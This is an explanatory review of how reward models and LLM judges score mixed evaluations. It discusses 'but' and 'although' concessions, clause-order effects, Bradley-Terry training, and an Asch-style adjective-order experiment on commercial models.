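# How reward models and model judges score hedged, concessive and mixed evaluations

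## Mixed evaluations and the models that score them

A mixed evaluation is a text that contains both favourable and unfavourable statements about the same object. Two examples are "The proof is correct but the exposition is hard to follow" and "The exposition is hard to follow but the proof is correct". These sentences use the same eleven words and state the same facts in opposite orders.

Language models now score a great deal of text that contains mixed evaluations. Some are reward models, which developers train on preference data to give a response a single number. Others are model judges, which are general language models prompted to grade a response or choose between responses. Here, "grader" means either kind. Developers use graders' scores to rank AI systems and to train new ones, and a quirk in a grader can carry over to a model trained on its scores.

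If the score measures the merits of the proof, a grader should probably score the two sentences alike, since they state the same facts. But many readers of English take the clause after "but" as the one the writer cares about, so the first sentence sounds like a complaint and the second like a pass. On that reading, the two writers have reached slightly different verdicts, and a grader may be right to score them differently.

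*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error. It treats a judge as a function that takes an instruction, candidate responses and surrounding context, and returns a score or ranking. Ideally, the output depends only on how well each response does the task. The paper defines a judge as biased when its output shifts systematically with attributes irrelevant to the task, such as tone or formatting, while the quality of the responses stays fixed. A judge makes an error when it misestimates the quality itself because it lacks knowledge or reasoning, as when it accepts 7 as the square root of 36. So a grader that overlooks a gap in a proof has made an error, while one that marks the proof down because the complaint came last is biased, provided that the order of the clauses carries no information. Because the order may carry information, a difference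 in score between the two sentences is not necessarily a fault.

### Scoring the feedback and scoring the proof

The answer also depends on what the grader is scoring. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for comments on a proof and the chatbot replies with the first of the two sentences. To decide whether that reply is good feedback, a grader should check whether the proof is correct, whether the exposition is hard to follow, and whether the student could do much with the comment (probably not, since it doesn't point to a passage). How favorable the comment is should hardly matter, since a negative comment such as "Step three divides by zero" may be excellent feedback.

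A grader can also be given the same sentence as evidence, without the proof, and asked to score the proof out of ten. In this case, the score should follow the balance of praise and criticism. The sentence might deserve a 4 as feedback but support a 7 for the proof it describes.

Language models are already used for the second task on people. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes an undergraduate research programme that had about 1,200 eligible applications left after a first filter. A language model read the applicants' statements of purpose and scored each sub-category of a rubric from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 18. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) comes closer to a mixed evaluation in the strict sense. Nine models played the part of a hiring manager, and each one read a candidate's completed questionnaire, listed pros and cons, and issued a recommendation.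 Each model therefore had to reach a verdict from a mixed evaluation it had written itself.

The two tasks are easy to confuse because the same experiment can be used for either. If adding a true criticism to a text lowers the score, that is worrying when the grader is scoring the text as feedback, but expected when it is scoring the thing being reviewed.

### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives a typical pair for a prompt asking why the sky is blue. One response credits Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other cites "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff". A human or AI annotator picks the better response, which becomes the chosen response, and the other becomes the rejected one.

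Choices like this are not yet scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that a stronger item wins more often. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes it in the form that reward models use:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

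Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, averaged over all the pairs. Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. If the scores were reversed, the probability would drop to 0.31 and the loss would rise to about 1.17. The correction is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the correction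 vanishes once the model is confident of the right ranking.

Adding 10 to both scores does not change the result, because the formula contains only their difference. *OR Else* (2026) notes that training therefore does not identify the zero of the scale. A reward of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt, which is why studies of wording compare two versions of a text.

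Several features of this recipe matter for qualified text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as limitations that the recipe has no place for ties and that it compresses every dimension of quality into one number. A trained model can still give two responses equal scores, but an ordinary training pair cannot record that an annotator found "correct but hard to follow" and its reverse equally good. The strength of a preference is usually lost too. According to Lambert's textbook, annotators sometimes rate responses on a scale, but the most common practice is to reduce those ratings to chosen and rejected.

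A label that records only which response won also omits the reason for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the model therefore has to infer what mattered from patterns across many pairs. If most winners in the data have a polite tone, the model can come to reward politeness even on prompts where it is irrelevant. Similarly, if most responses that admit doubt lost, a model may learn to mark down the admission along with the mistakes.

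A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each one. To build a reward model, developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a layer that turns a hidden state into a single number, the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model that uses a linear layer for this. Its developers trained it on human preference pairs and treat its score as a proxy for quality.

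Usually that layer reads only the hidden state at the last token, because the causal mask lets the computation at each token draw on that token and earlier ones but not later ones. In "The proof is correct but the exposition is hard to follow", the hidden state at "correct" contains nothing about the exposition. Only the final position has access to the whole response, so it can act as a summary, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) explains. Nikulkov (2026) adds in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the standard recipe applies the loss at that final token and discards the outputs at all the others. The model is therefore not trained to produce a sensible score halfway through a sentence.

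The two opening sentences produce different hidden states at the last position, and nothing in the architecture forces a reward model to give them the same score. The model need not favour whichever clause comes last, though, because the last position can use information from the first clause as easily as from the second.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the score to work. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert's lecture states the goal as maximising

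$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x, y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward for responses $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The reward is a score for the whole response, so if a 200-word answer loses half a point over one "probably", the score doesn't show which word caused the loss.

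### How a model judge scores

A model judge needs only a prompt, not special training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to use one. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, now more often called pointwise, it scores one answer. Either method can include a reference answer for the judge to check against.

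The number of comparisons in pairwise grading grows with the square of the number of systems, so ranking 10 systems takes 45 pairings per question and ranking 100 takes 4,950. Pairwise grading is also prone to position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it is listed, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. Pointwise grading takes fewer judgments when there are many systems, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two answers and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

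Whether a judge grades responses singly or in pairs affects what a study of wording can detect. A judge that very slightly prefers one of the two opening sentences might give both a 7 when it grades them singly, yet pick the same one every time it sees them together. Researchers can also derive preferences from pointwise scores by checking which is higher, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does, but this method misses any preference too small to change the score. Reward models learn from pairs and then score each response alone.

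A reference answer helps most when there is something definite to check. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges grade a single student solution using a rubric and a reference answer. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a reference gives the judge a target for correctness and coverage and makes it less likely to reward mere length. Much open-ended writing has no suitable reference. A reference only partly helps in judging feedback on a proof, because it can show whether the proof is correct but not how bluntly the feedback should say so.

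In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. They give no instructions about hedges, concessions or tone, so the judge has to rely on whatever it learned in training.

Reward models and judges now overlap. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which have the scoring layer described above, from generative ones, which use the model's ability to produce text. A generative reward model may write a critique, or its developers may use the probability it assigns to a word such as "yes" as the score. Developers can also train a reward model on preference labels from a judge, and the reward model may then pick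 up the judge's leanings.

### The vocabulary of qualified text

Valence is whether a statement is favourable or unfavourable. "The proof is correct" has positive valence, and "the exposition is hard to follow" has negative valence. Valence is independent of how firmly the writer makes the statement. "The proof is probably correct" is favourable and tentative, while "the proof is certainly wrong" is unfavourable and firm.

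A hedge, or weakener, lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "I think the proof is correct". A strengthener raises it, as in "The proof is undoubtedly correct". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) divides both groups further. Some hedges, such as "somewhat", soften the content of the claim rather than the speaker's confidence in it. A critic who calls a proof "somewhat hard to follow" is making a milder criticism but may be quite sure of it. Some strengtheners, such as "I am certain", assert confidence, while others, such as "realize", take for granted that what follows is true. A speaker can also use no marker at all. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all three options with one answer about the capital of Mauritania: "It's Nouakchott" (unmarked), "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" (strengthened), and "I'm not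 sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" (hedged).

Researchers often use word lists to count such markers in bulk. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list that includes "might", "perhaps" and "probably" as hedges and "clearly" and "certainly" as strengtheners. It skips a match if a negation appears in the three preceding words, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confidence. Such lists find hedges fairly well but are much worse at finding concessions, which depend on how two statements relate.

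A concession grants a point that counts against one's conclusion while keeping the conclusion, as in "Although the exposition is hard to follow, the proof is correct." The fullest definition comes from Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), a linguistic account of how the parts of a text fit together. In RST, the writer of a concession favours the main statement, does not deny the other one, and acknowledges that the two seem to conflict. Seeing that they are compatible is supposed to raise the reader's regard for the main statement. The RST site gives the example "Tempting as it may be, we shouldn't embrace every popular issue that comes along." In plain contrast, the two statements have equal standing. A concession need not involve hedging, since a writer can be entirely sure of both halves. Some mixed evaluations contain no concession, such as "The proof is correct. The exposition is hard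 to follow," which puts the two judgements side by side.

Order effects are also easiest to see in that version, without "but" or "although". If a grader gives the proof an 8 when the praise comes first and a 6 when the criticism comes first, the opening has counted for more (primacy). If the scores are reversed, the ending has counted for more (recency).

A matched pair, which linguists call a "minimal pair", consists of two texts that differ only in the feature being tested, so that any difference in score can be attributed to that feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with "The answer is", keeping the question and the answer the same. Matching is rarely perfect. The hedged version here is seven words longer and contains a "but", so a grader that penalizes length or contrast could give it a lower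 score without reacting to the doubt. The two sentences about the proof are matched unusually closely, with the same words and length, though swapping their clauses also changes which one follows "but".

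## What "but" and "although" should change in a score

Swapping the two halves of "The proof is correct but the exposition is hard to follow" changes both which judgement comes last and which one follows "but". If the score changes, the grader may be responding only to what comes last, a recency effect that is probably a bias, or it may be responding to "but", which could mean it is interpreting the sentence correctly. To tell these apart, we need some idea of how much "but" should matter, and some sentences in which position and connective don't change together. Below, P is the favourable clause (the proof is correct) and N is the unfavourable one (the exposition is hard to follow).

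### Which clause carries the conclusion

Janssens and Schaeken (2016), in *‘But’ Implicatures*, note that a sentence with "but" is true in the same circumstances as the one with "and". However, listeners draw different conclusions from the two. In their example, "The milk is sour, but I am thirsty", the first half suggests that the speaker won't drink the milk and the second half suggests that the speaker will. Linguists have claimed that the second half has more weight, so the listener should expect the speaker to drink it. If the halves were reversed, the listener should conclude that the speaker probably won't.

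Neither half of that sentence mentions drinking. Similarly, in the sentences about the proof, neither clause gives an overall verdict, so the reader has to infer one.

In *Slovenian Lectures*, the linguist Ducrot compares two remarks from Proust about a man named Swann. The earlier remark has an unfavourable point before "but" and a favourable one after it. After Odette stops loving him, it becomes "he's not positively ugly if you like, but he's ridiculous". Both remarks then mention his quiff, eyeglass and smile in nearly the same words. These details support admiration or mockery depending on what came after "but".

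Grote, Lenke and Stede (1995), in *Ma(r)king concessions in English and German*, give a general scheme for concessions. One statement, A, would normally lead to a conclusion C, but a second statement, B, leads to the opposite conclusion and is the stronger reason in the context. In "The exposition is hard to follow but the proof is correct", the poor exposition (A) is a reason to send the solution back for rewriting (C), but the correctness of the proof (B) is a stronger reason not to. In "The proof is correct but the exposition is hard to follow", correctness is a reason to accept the solution, but the poor exposition outweighs it. Two teachers who wrote these sentences would agree on the facts about the proof but could give the student different instructions.

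"Although" marks the clause that the writer concedes, so the conclusion lies in the main clause, whichever comes first. Grote and colleagues cite an example from Elhadad and McKeown. People would normally say "He failed the exam, but he is smart. Let's hire him", but not "He failed the exam, although he is smart. Let's hire him". The facts and their order are the same, but "although" makes the failure the main point, so the recommendation no longer follows.

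"P but N" and "N but P" are therefore not paraphrases. "P but N" is much closer in meaning to "Although P, N". A grader that uses these sentences as evidence about the proof should probably score "P but N" lower than "N but P", and ignoring the difference misses part of the meaning.

But the difference should be modest. Janssens and Schaeken asked Dutch-speaking adults what a character would conclude from sentences with "but". When a sentence paired a strong argument with a weak one, participants mostly followed the strong one, whichever side of "but" it was on. They also describe an earlier experiment with 63 adults, in which some sentences contained an irrelevant argument, such as "Chocolate is very tasty, but I have blond hair". Most participants concluded that the character would eat the chocolate. A speaker can also cancel the effect of "but" by continuing with "nevertheless".

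A grader should let a connective like "but" or "although" decide only close calls, and otherwise score the content. "The proof is correct but the font is ugly" is still a favorable report on a proof. If the grader is scoring how good the sentence is as feedback, the connective should hardly matter.

Some concessions contain no verdict. Grote and colleagues distinguish conceding to persuade from two other uses. A writer may only want to report something surprising, as in "Although it was December, no snow fell". Another may want to prevent a wrong inference, as in "The classrooms are small, though not unsuitable", where the second half is an afterthought that limits the criticism.

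They also found that these uses have typical orders. A writer trying to persuade usually grants the opposing point before giving their own. With "but", too, the conclusion comes second. So in ordinary persuasive text, the clause that matters most is often the last one. A model that had learned only to weight the last clause would get most such sentences right but fail on the less common "P, although N".

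### Sentiment rules for "but"

Before large language models, programmers faced the same problem in sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as favourable or unfavourable. Counting positive and negative words doesn't capture the effect of "but", so several older systems included a rule for it.

*Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis* (Vilares, Gómez-Rodríguez and Alonso, 2016) describes a system that multiplies the sentiment of the clause before "but" by 0.75 and leaves the clause after it unchanged. In the paper's main example, "He is not very handsome, but he has something that I really like", the word "handsome" starts at 4, "very" raises it to 5, and "not" reduces it to 1. The rule for "but" then reduces that to 0.75. The second clause contributes 1.15, for a total of 1.90.

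Suppose that a correct proof is worth +3 and a hard exposition −2 (these values are only for illustration). Under this rule the two orders come out as follows:

$$\text{P but N: } 0.75 \times 3 - 2 = 0.25 \qquad \text{N but P: } 0.75 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.5$$

Joining the clauses with "and" would give a score of 1 in either order. Both "but" sentences score above zero because the praise is stronger than the criticism, and the order changes only the size of the score. This is roughly how one would want a grader to behave, although 0.75 is a design choice and not a measurement of how people read.

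In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) used a stricter rule, that the sentiment of "A but B" should match the sentiment of B. They applied it softly, so that a label can satisfy the rule to some degree. If a neural network gives B a 0.9 probability of being positive, calling the whole sentence positive satisfies the rule to degree (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, and calling it negative to degree 0.55. They used the rule to adjust the network's predictions and to train the network to imitate those adjusted predictions.

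In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) repeated this work with 100 random starting points, because accuracy varied a lot from run to run. Adjusting the predictions raised average accuracy on "but" sentences from 80.3% to 89.6%. Training the network to imitate the adjusted predictions added at most about two points. They also tested ELMo, an early language model that represents each word according to its context. In a comparison that used only whole sentences for training, ELMo raised accuracy on "but" sentences from 78.7% to 86.5% without the rule. Adding the rule brought it to 87.2%, which was not a statistically significant gain. ELMo had apparently learned most of the pattern from ordinary text.

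Krishna and colleagues also asked nine people to rate each sentence as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). One film review read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The rule would make it positive, but its average rating was 0.56, which is almost neutral. On the sentences with the clearest ratings, adjusting the predictions to fit the rule lowered average accuracy. People seem to take the first clause into account, and a grader should too.

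*An Automatic Contextual Analysis and Clustering Classifiers Ensemble approach to Sentiment Analysis* (2017) describes a program that deletes the words on the downplayed side of a contrast before classifying a review. Deleting them may barely reduce accuracy. In *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), a model classified 410 "but" sentences with 84.39% accuracy from the second clause alone, compared with 84.63% from the full sentence. But that model only had to choose between positive and negative. Deletion would be a serious mistake when scoring out of ten, because "The proof is correct but the exposition is hard to follow" would get the same score as "The exposition is hard to follow."

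*Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) reports that the rule lowered performance on a second dataset, in which 413 of the 3,775 items contained an "A but B" sentence.

*A Hybrid Persian Sentiment Analysis Framework* (2019) groups "although" with "but" and takes the sentiment of whichever clause comes second. In English, that rule would work for "Although N, P", but for "P, although N" it would choose the conceded clause.

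### What language models make of concession

ELMo's success shows that a model can learn which clause counts more in a "but" sentence. A model that always gave more weight to the last clause would produce the same answers, so this success doesn't show that ELMo understands concession.

Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested the meaning more directly in *WUGNECTIVES*, using sentences about made-up things so that a model could not rely on what it already knew. A typical one is "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". The "although" only makes sense if wugs are leafy vegetables, since otherwise the preference would not be surprising. The model then has to answer yes or no when asked whether wugs are leafy vegetables. A causal version, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", supports the same answer.

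The full set has 740 such items, covering 41 connectives. Each item appears in 12 differently worded prompts, which makes 8,880 questions. Four hundred items involve concession, with connectives such as "but", "although", "even though" and "however". The rest involve causes, examples or the order of events.

Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models from the Qwen-2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 families, with between 500 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen of them scored at least five points above the 50% expected from guessing on causal connectives, but all 17 scored at chance level on concessive ones. They did especially badly when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, often scoring below chance.

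Scores below chance suggest a consistent misreading. A model that ignored "although" and treated hating leafy vegetables as the reason for preferring wugs would infer that wugs are not leafy. This would explain the scores, but it is only a guess, because Brubaker and colleagues did not test it.

A connective's frequency in a large collection of web text did not predict performance, so rarity doesn't explain the failure. Larger models did no better with the made-up words. One 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, did better than related models on every type of connective except concession. When the researchers replaced the made-up words with real ones such as "mangos" and "kale", larger models improved on all types, but least on concession.

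These results are a reason for caution about small graders, but they are weaker evidence about the strongest current judges, which are far larger than any model in the test. The task is also harder than the one a grader faces. In the wug sentence, the speaker states a preference and the model has to infer an unstated fact behind it. A grader reading "Although the exposition is hard to follow, the proof is correct" only needs to know which clause is the main one, which a model might manage even if it fails the wug task.

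In *No, they did not*, Kim, Yu and Ettinger (2022) tested whether six small models favour the main clause or just the most recent one. They gave the models sentences such as "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog", to which a second speaker replies "No, he did not" or "No, he does not". The first reply denies the adoption, which is the main point, and the second denies the side remark about French cuisine. All six models preferred the reply to the main clause more often than chance, and BERT and RoBERTa did so almost every time.

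In these sentences, however, the verb of the main clause is also the more recent one. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a control with "and", as in "The nurse has interest in French cuisine and adopted a rescue dog". Neither part is a side remark here, so any remaining preference has to come from something else, such as position. Most of the models dropped to about 50%. BERT and RoBERTa still leaned towards the recent verb, though much less than before, and DistilGPT2 leaned towards the earlier one. Recency therefore doesn't fully explain the preference for the main clause, at least in BERT and RoBERTa. The smaller models' choices depended heavily on the verb itself, and they generally favoured "did" and "does".

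A relative clause with "who" is not a concession, and five of these six models read text in both directions, unlike the reward models that read from left to right. The method carries over best. Kim and colleagues needed the "and" sentences to separate the two explanations.

### Whether conceding persuades people

Besides favouring one clause over another, a concession might make the whole text more convincing, as assumed in Rhetorical Structure Theory. If concessions have this effect on people, it should appear in the preferences used to train reward models.

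Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, studied concessions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Posters award a "delta" to comments that persuade them. The study compared comments that won a delta with similar ones in the same discussions that did not. It counted only concessions that grant a point the other person has made, as in "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides".

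An expert found 99 of these concessions in the winning comments and 130 in the losing ones, so 43% were in winning comments. The losing comments also used "but" more often, 5,908 times against 4,403, which again puts the winning share at 43%. Conceding a point therefore seems to have made no difference. Crowd workers labelled two further samples and found 78 concessions in winning comments against 101 in losing ones in the first, and 85 against 83 in the second. Only the first of those two differences was statistically significant.

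The result was different for comments on Yahoo News, which annotators had marked for whether they contained persuasive language or an attempt to persuade. A classifier found concessions in 49% of the persuasive comments and 33% of the others. The size of the gap is uncertain because the classifier was not very accurate. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 46% on the forum's test data.

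A delta records that somebody changed their mind, while the Yahoo label records how a comment looks to an outsider. Musi and colleagues suggest that readers may see concessions as routine on a forum that requires courtesy. The annotators who compare chatbot responses are usually outsiders too, so they could reward a response for sounding fair-minded even if its concession would not have persuaded them. That is a guess, but a test should allow for graders that like or dislike concessions in general, whichever side the concession favors.

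### A test that separates order from concession

The two "but" sentences can't separate the effect of recency from that of concession, because the clause after "but" always comes last. An "although" clause can come first or last, so "although" sentences make it possible to tell the two effects apart. The table shows all the combinations and the score each account predicts for the proof.

| Sentence | Comes last | Main point | If only recency matters | If only concession matters |
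|---|---|---|---|---|
| Although P, N | N | N | lower | lower |
| N, although P | P | N | higher | lower |
| P, although N | N | P | lower | higher |
| Although N, P | P | P | higher | higher |
| P but N | N | N | lower | lower |
| N but P | P | P | higher | higher |
| P and N | N | neither | lower | same |
| N and P | P | neither | higher | same |

Changing "Although P, N" to "N, although P" reverses the order but keeps the criticism, N, as the main clause. Changing it to "P, although N" keeps the order but makes P the main clause. All eight versions of the proof sentence have eleven words, so they are well matched in length. A grader with a primacy effect would show the reverse of the recency pattern.

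A real grader may respond to both things, so it helps to measure each one. Suppose that the score is

$$s = m + rL + cM$$

where $m$ is a baseline, $L$ is +1 if the praise comes last and −1 if the criticism does, and $M$ is +1 if the praise is the main point, −1 if the criticism is, and 0 with "and". Then $r$ is the effect of recency and $c$ is the effect of concession. The two "but" sentences differ by $2(r + c)$ and the two "and" sentences by $2r$.

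Two hypothetical graders both have a baseline of 6. The first has $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$, so it mostly follows the meaning. The second has $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$, so it mostly follows the order. Both give "P but N" a 5 and "N but P" a 7, so they would look identical in a study that used only "but". On "N, although P", the first grader gives 5.4 and the second gives 6.6. On "P, although N", the first gives 6.6 and the second gives 5.4.

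It is worth using all four "although" sentences, because a grader might also like or dislike sentences that begin with "although". That preference would distort either of the single comparisons above, but it cancels in the average of two:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(s_{\text{P, although N}} - s_{\text{Although P, N}}) + (s_{\text{Although N, P}} - s_{\text{N, although P}})\big]$$

The *WUGNECTIVES* results suggest also comparing the score gap between "Although P, N" and "Although N, P" with the gap between "P and N" and "N and P". If a grader ignores "although" at the start of a sentence, the first gap should be no larger than the second.

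The "and" sentences are not a perfectly neutral baseline. Grote and colleagues note that after "on the one hand … on the other hand", readers tend to treat the last clause as more important, although neither phrase means that. Readers may do something similar with "and", in which case a small recency effect would be reasonable. Clause order can also affect models for reasons unrelated to importance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to estimate whether two statements were both true. Swapping the statements around "and" changed the estimates. The paper warns against concluding that the model's beliefs depend on order, because training does not require the two versions to have the same hidden states.

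When a good grader scores the proof, $c$ should be positive but small enough that a serious flaw outweighs a trivial merit in any position, and $r$ should be close to zero. When it scores the sentence as feedback, $c$ and $r$ should both be close to zero. Nobody can derive the right value of $c$ from grammar alone, so human raters should also score the same sentences. The clauses should vary too, because if one is much stronger than the other, the content will decide the score, as it did with the chocolate, and the connective will seem not to matter.

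A search found no studies that had run this design, or an equivalent one, on reward models or model judges. The closest was *Not X, but When* (2026), which gave graders Mandarin sentences of the form "not X, but Y" and reordered them as "Y, not X". In those sentences, the writer rejects X instead of conceding it. Experiments on adjective order vary position without any connective, so they can measure something like $r$ but not $c$.

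## Praise first or criticism first

The list "humorous, strong, important, restrained, ungenerous, unreliable" has no "but" or "although" to mark a main point. If a grader scores the person described differently when the last three words come first, it is responding to order alone. A few experiments have tried this or something close to it and found both primacy and recency, in one case in the same model.

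### How order can affect a score

Either the opening or the ending of a text could have more effect on its score. Most graders process text from left to right, so the opening can influence how they process everything after it, but the ending is closest to the position where they compute the score.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) suggests that reading in one direction favours the opening. In its experiments, models were trained to recall the items of a list in any order. A recurrent network, which reads strictly from left to right, remembered the start of the list almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first item. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. Recall is a different task from scoring, so this shows only that one-way reading can produce primacy.

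An ordinary reward model's outputs before the last token mean very little, so it is hard to tell which part of a response its score comes from. Nikulkov compared the outputs halfway through each response. At that point, ordinary reward models built on seven different language models scored the better response higher 48% to 60% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 84% to 94% on full responses.

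To make the partial scores meaningful, Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, the penalties for one response are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (r_k - \bar{r}_K)^2 \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - \bar{r}_k)^2$$

The lookahead penalty compares every partial score with the final one, and the smoothness penalty compares each score with the next. Training treats the later score as a fixed target, so both penalties pull earlier scores towards later ones and not the reverse. In the main experiments, the lookahead penalty has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness penalty a weight of 0.1.

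A squared penalty of this kind is smallest when the partial score equals the average final score of training responses that begin the same way. If half of the training responses beginning "The proof is correct" end with a score of 2 and half with a score of 1, the best partial score after those words is 1.5. If the next word is "but", and most responses that continue this way end at 1, the partial score should fall towards 1 before any criticism appears. A partial score is therefore a forecast of the final score, based on what usually comes next in the training data.

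With these penalties, a reward model with 32 billion parameters picked the better response 88.9% of the time using its scores halfway through the responses, up from 60.1%. Its accuracy on full responses hardly changed. High partial scores still tended to underestimate the final score. Scores also often jumped at the marker that ends a response, since until then the text could have continued with something wrong.

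Nikulkov illustrates the method with five answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The plain answer "Rome" received the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome". In "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", it fell after "Rome" and partly recovered once the nickname turned out to be right. "Rome, GA" and "Rome, also known as The City of Love" lost points for their endings. A few words before or after a correct answer can change its score, even when they add no error.

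None of these examples puts the same statements in two orders. If one did, only a difference in the final scores would show an order effect, because the partial scores can differ without one. Suppose that a text's score starts at 0, rises to 1.5 after the praise and falls to 0.8 after the criticism. With the criticism first, the score falls to −1 and then rises to 0.8. The praise seems to be worth 1.5 points in one version and 1.8 in the other, but the final scores are equal, so there is no order effect.

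Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, found shifts in GPT-2, an early language model, like the hypothetical fall at "but" in the earlier example. They trained small models on its hidden states for two million Reddit sentences to predict, at each word, how favourable the whole sentence would turn out to be. Another language model rated the sentences. In some of their examples, the predicted sentiment rose or fell and then swung to the opposite side at "but", before the second clause had begun. In others, it started near neutral and moved up or down depending on the preceding words. The predictions were accurate on new sentences, with the predicted percentiles off by at most 1.8 percentage points at "but".

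GPT-2's hidden states therefore contain information about how a sentence with "but" will probably continue. That doesn't show how much weight a grader would give each clause after processing both.

### Asch's experiment on language models

Psychologists usually trace the study of order in mixed descriptions to a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch. As Hämäläinen (2025) describes it in *On Psychology of AI*, people read six adjectives about a person, ordered from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse. They then described the person in their own words and chose between opposites such as "generous" and "ungenerous". The adjectives they read first influenced their impressions more than the later ones.

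Hämäläinen adapted the experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025. Each description contained three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, chosen at random from Asch's 18 pairs of opposites, with no more than one adjective from any pair. Swapping the first three adjectives with the last three gave a second description with the same content, and the experiment used 200 such pairs of descriptions.

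In the first test, Hämäläinen told the model that the user could invite only one of two candidates to an interview and had it answer "A" or "B". In the second, the model rated one candidate at a time, from 1 to 5, on whether the user should interview them. Hämäläinen then checked which version of each pair had the higher rating.

| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
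| Choice: praise-first candidate | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Choice: criticism-first candidate | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Choice: no preference or refusal | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Rating: praise-first higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rating: criticism-first higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Rating: equal | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

When GPT-4o had to choose, it favoured the candidate whose good qualities were listed first, as Asch's participants had. Claude arguably gave the best available answer, refusing every time on the grounds that the candidates had the same characteristics in a different order.

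Gemini may have split evenly because the order of the adjectives did not affect its choices, or because it chose by the order of the candidates. The praise-first candidate was randomly assigned to be A or B, so a model that always answered "A" would also pick it about half the time. Hämäläinen does not report how often each model chose A, so the reported results don't show which explanation is right.

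In the ratings, by contrast, all three models favored criticism first. GPT-4o and Claude rated the two versions equally in most pairs. Excluding ties, the criticism-first version scored higher in 46 of 65 pairs for GPT-4o (71%), 35 of 45 for Claude (78%) and 118 of 121 for Gemini (98%). If order made no difference, a split as uneven as GPT-4o's would occur only about once in a thousand tries, and the other two would be rarer still. The results don't include the size of the differences, so the average loss from ending on criticism is unknown.

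### Why the two formats disagree

Only GPT-4o reversed direction. Claude made no choices to compare, and Gemini went from an even split to strong recency.

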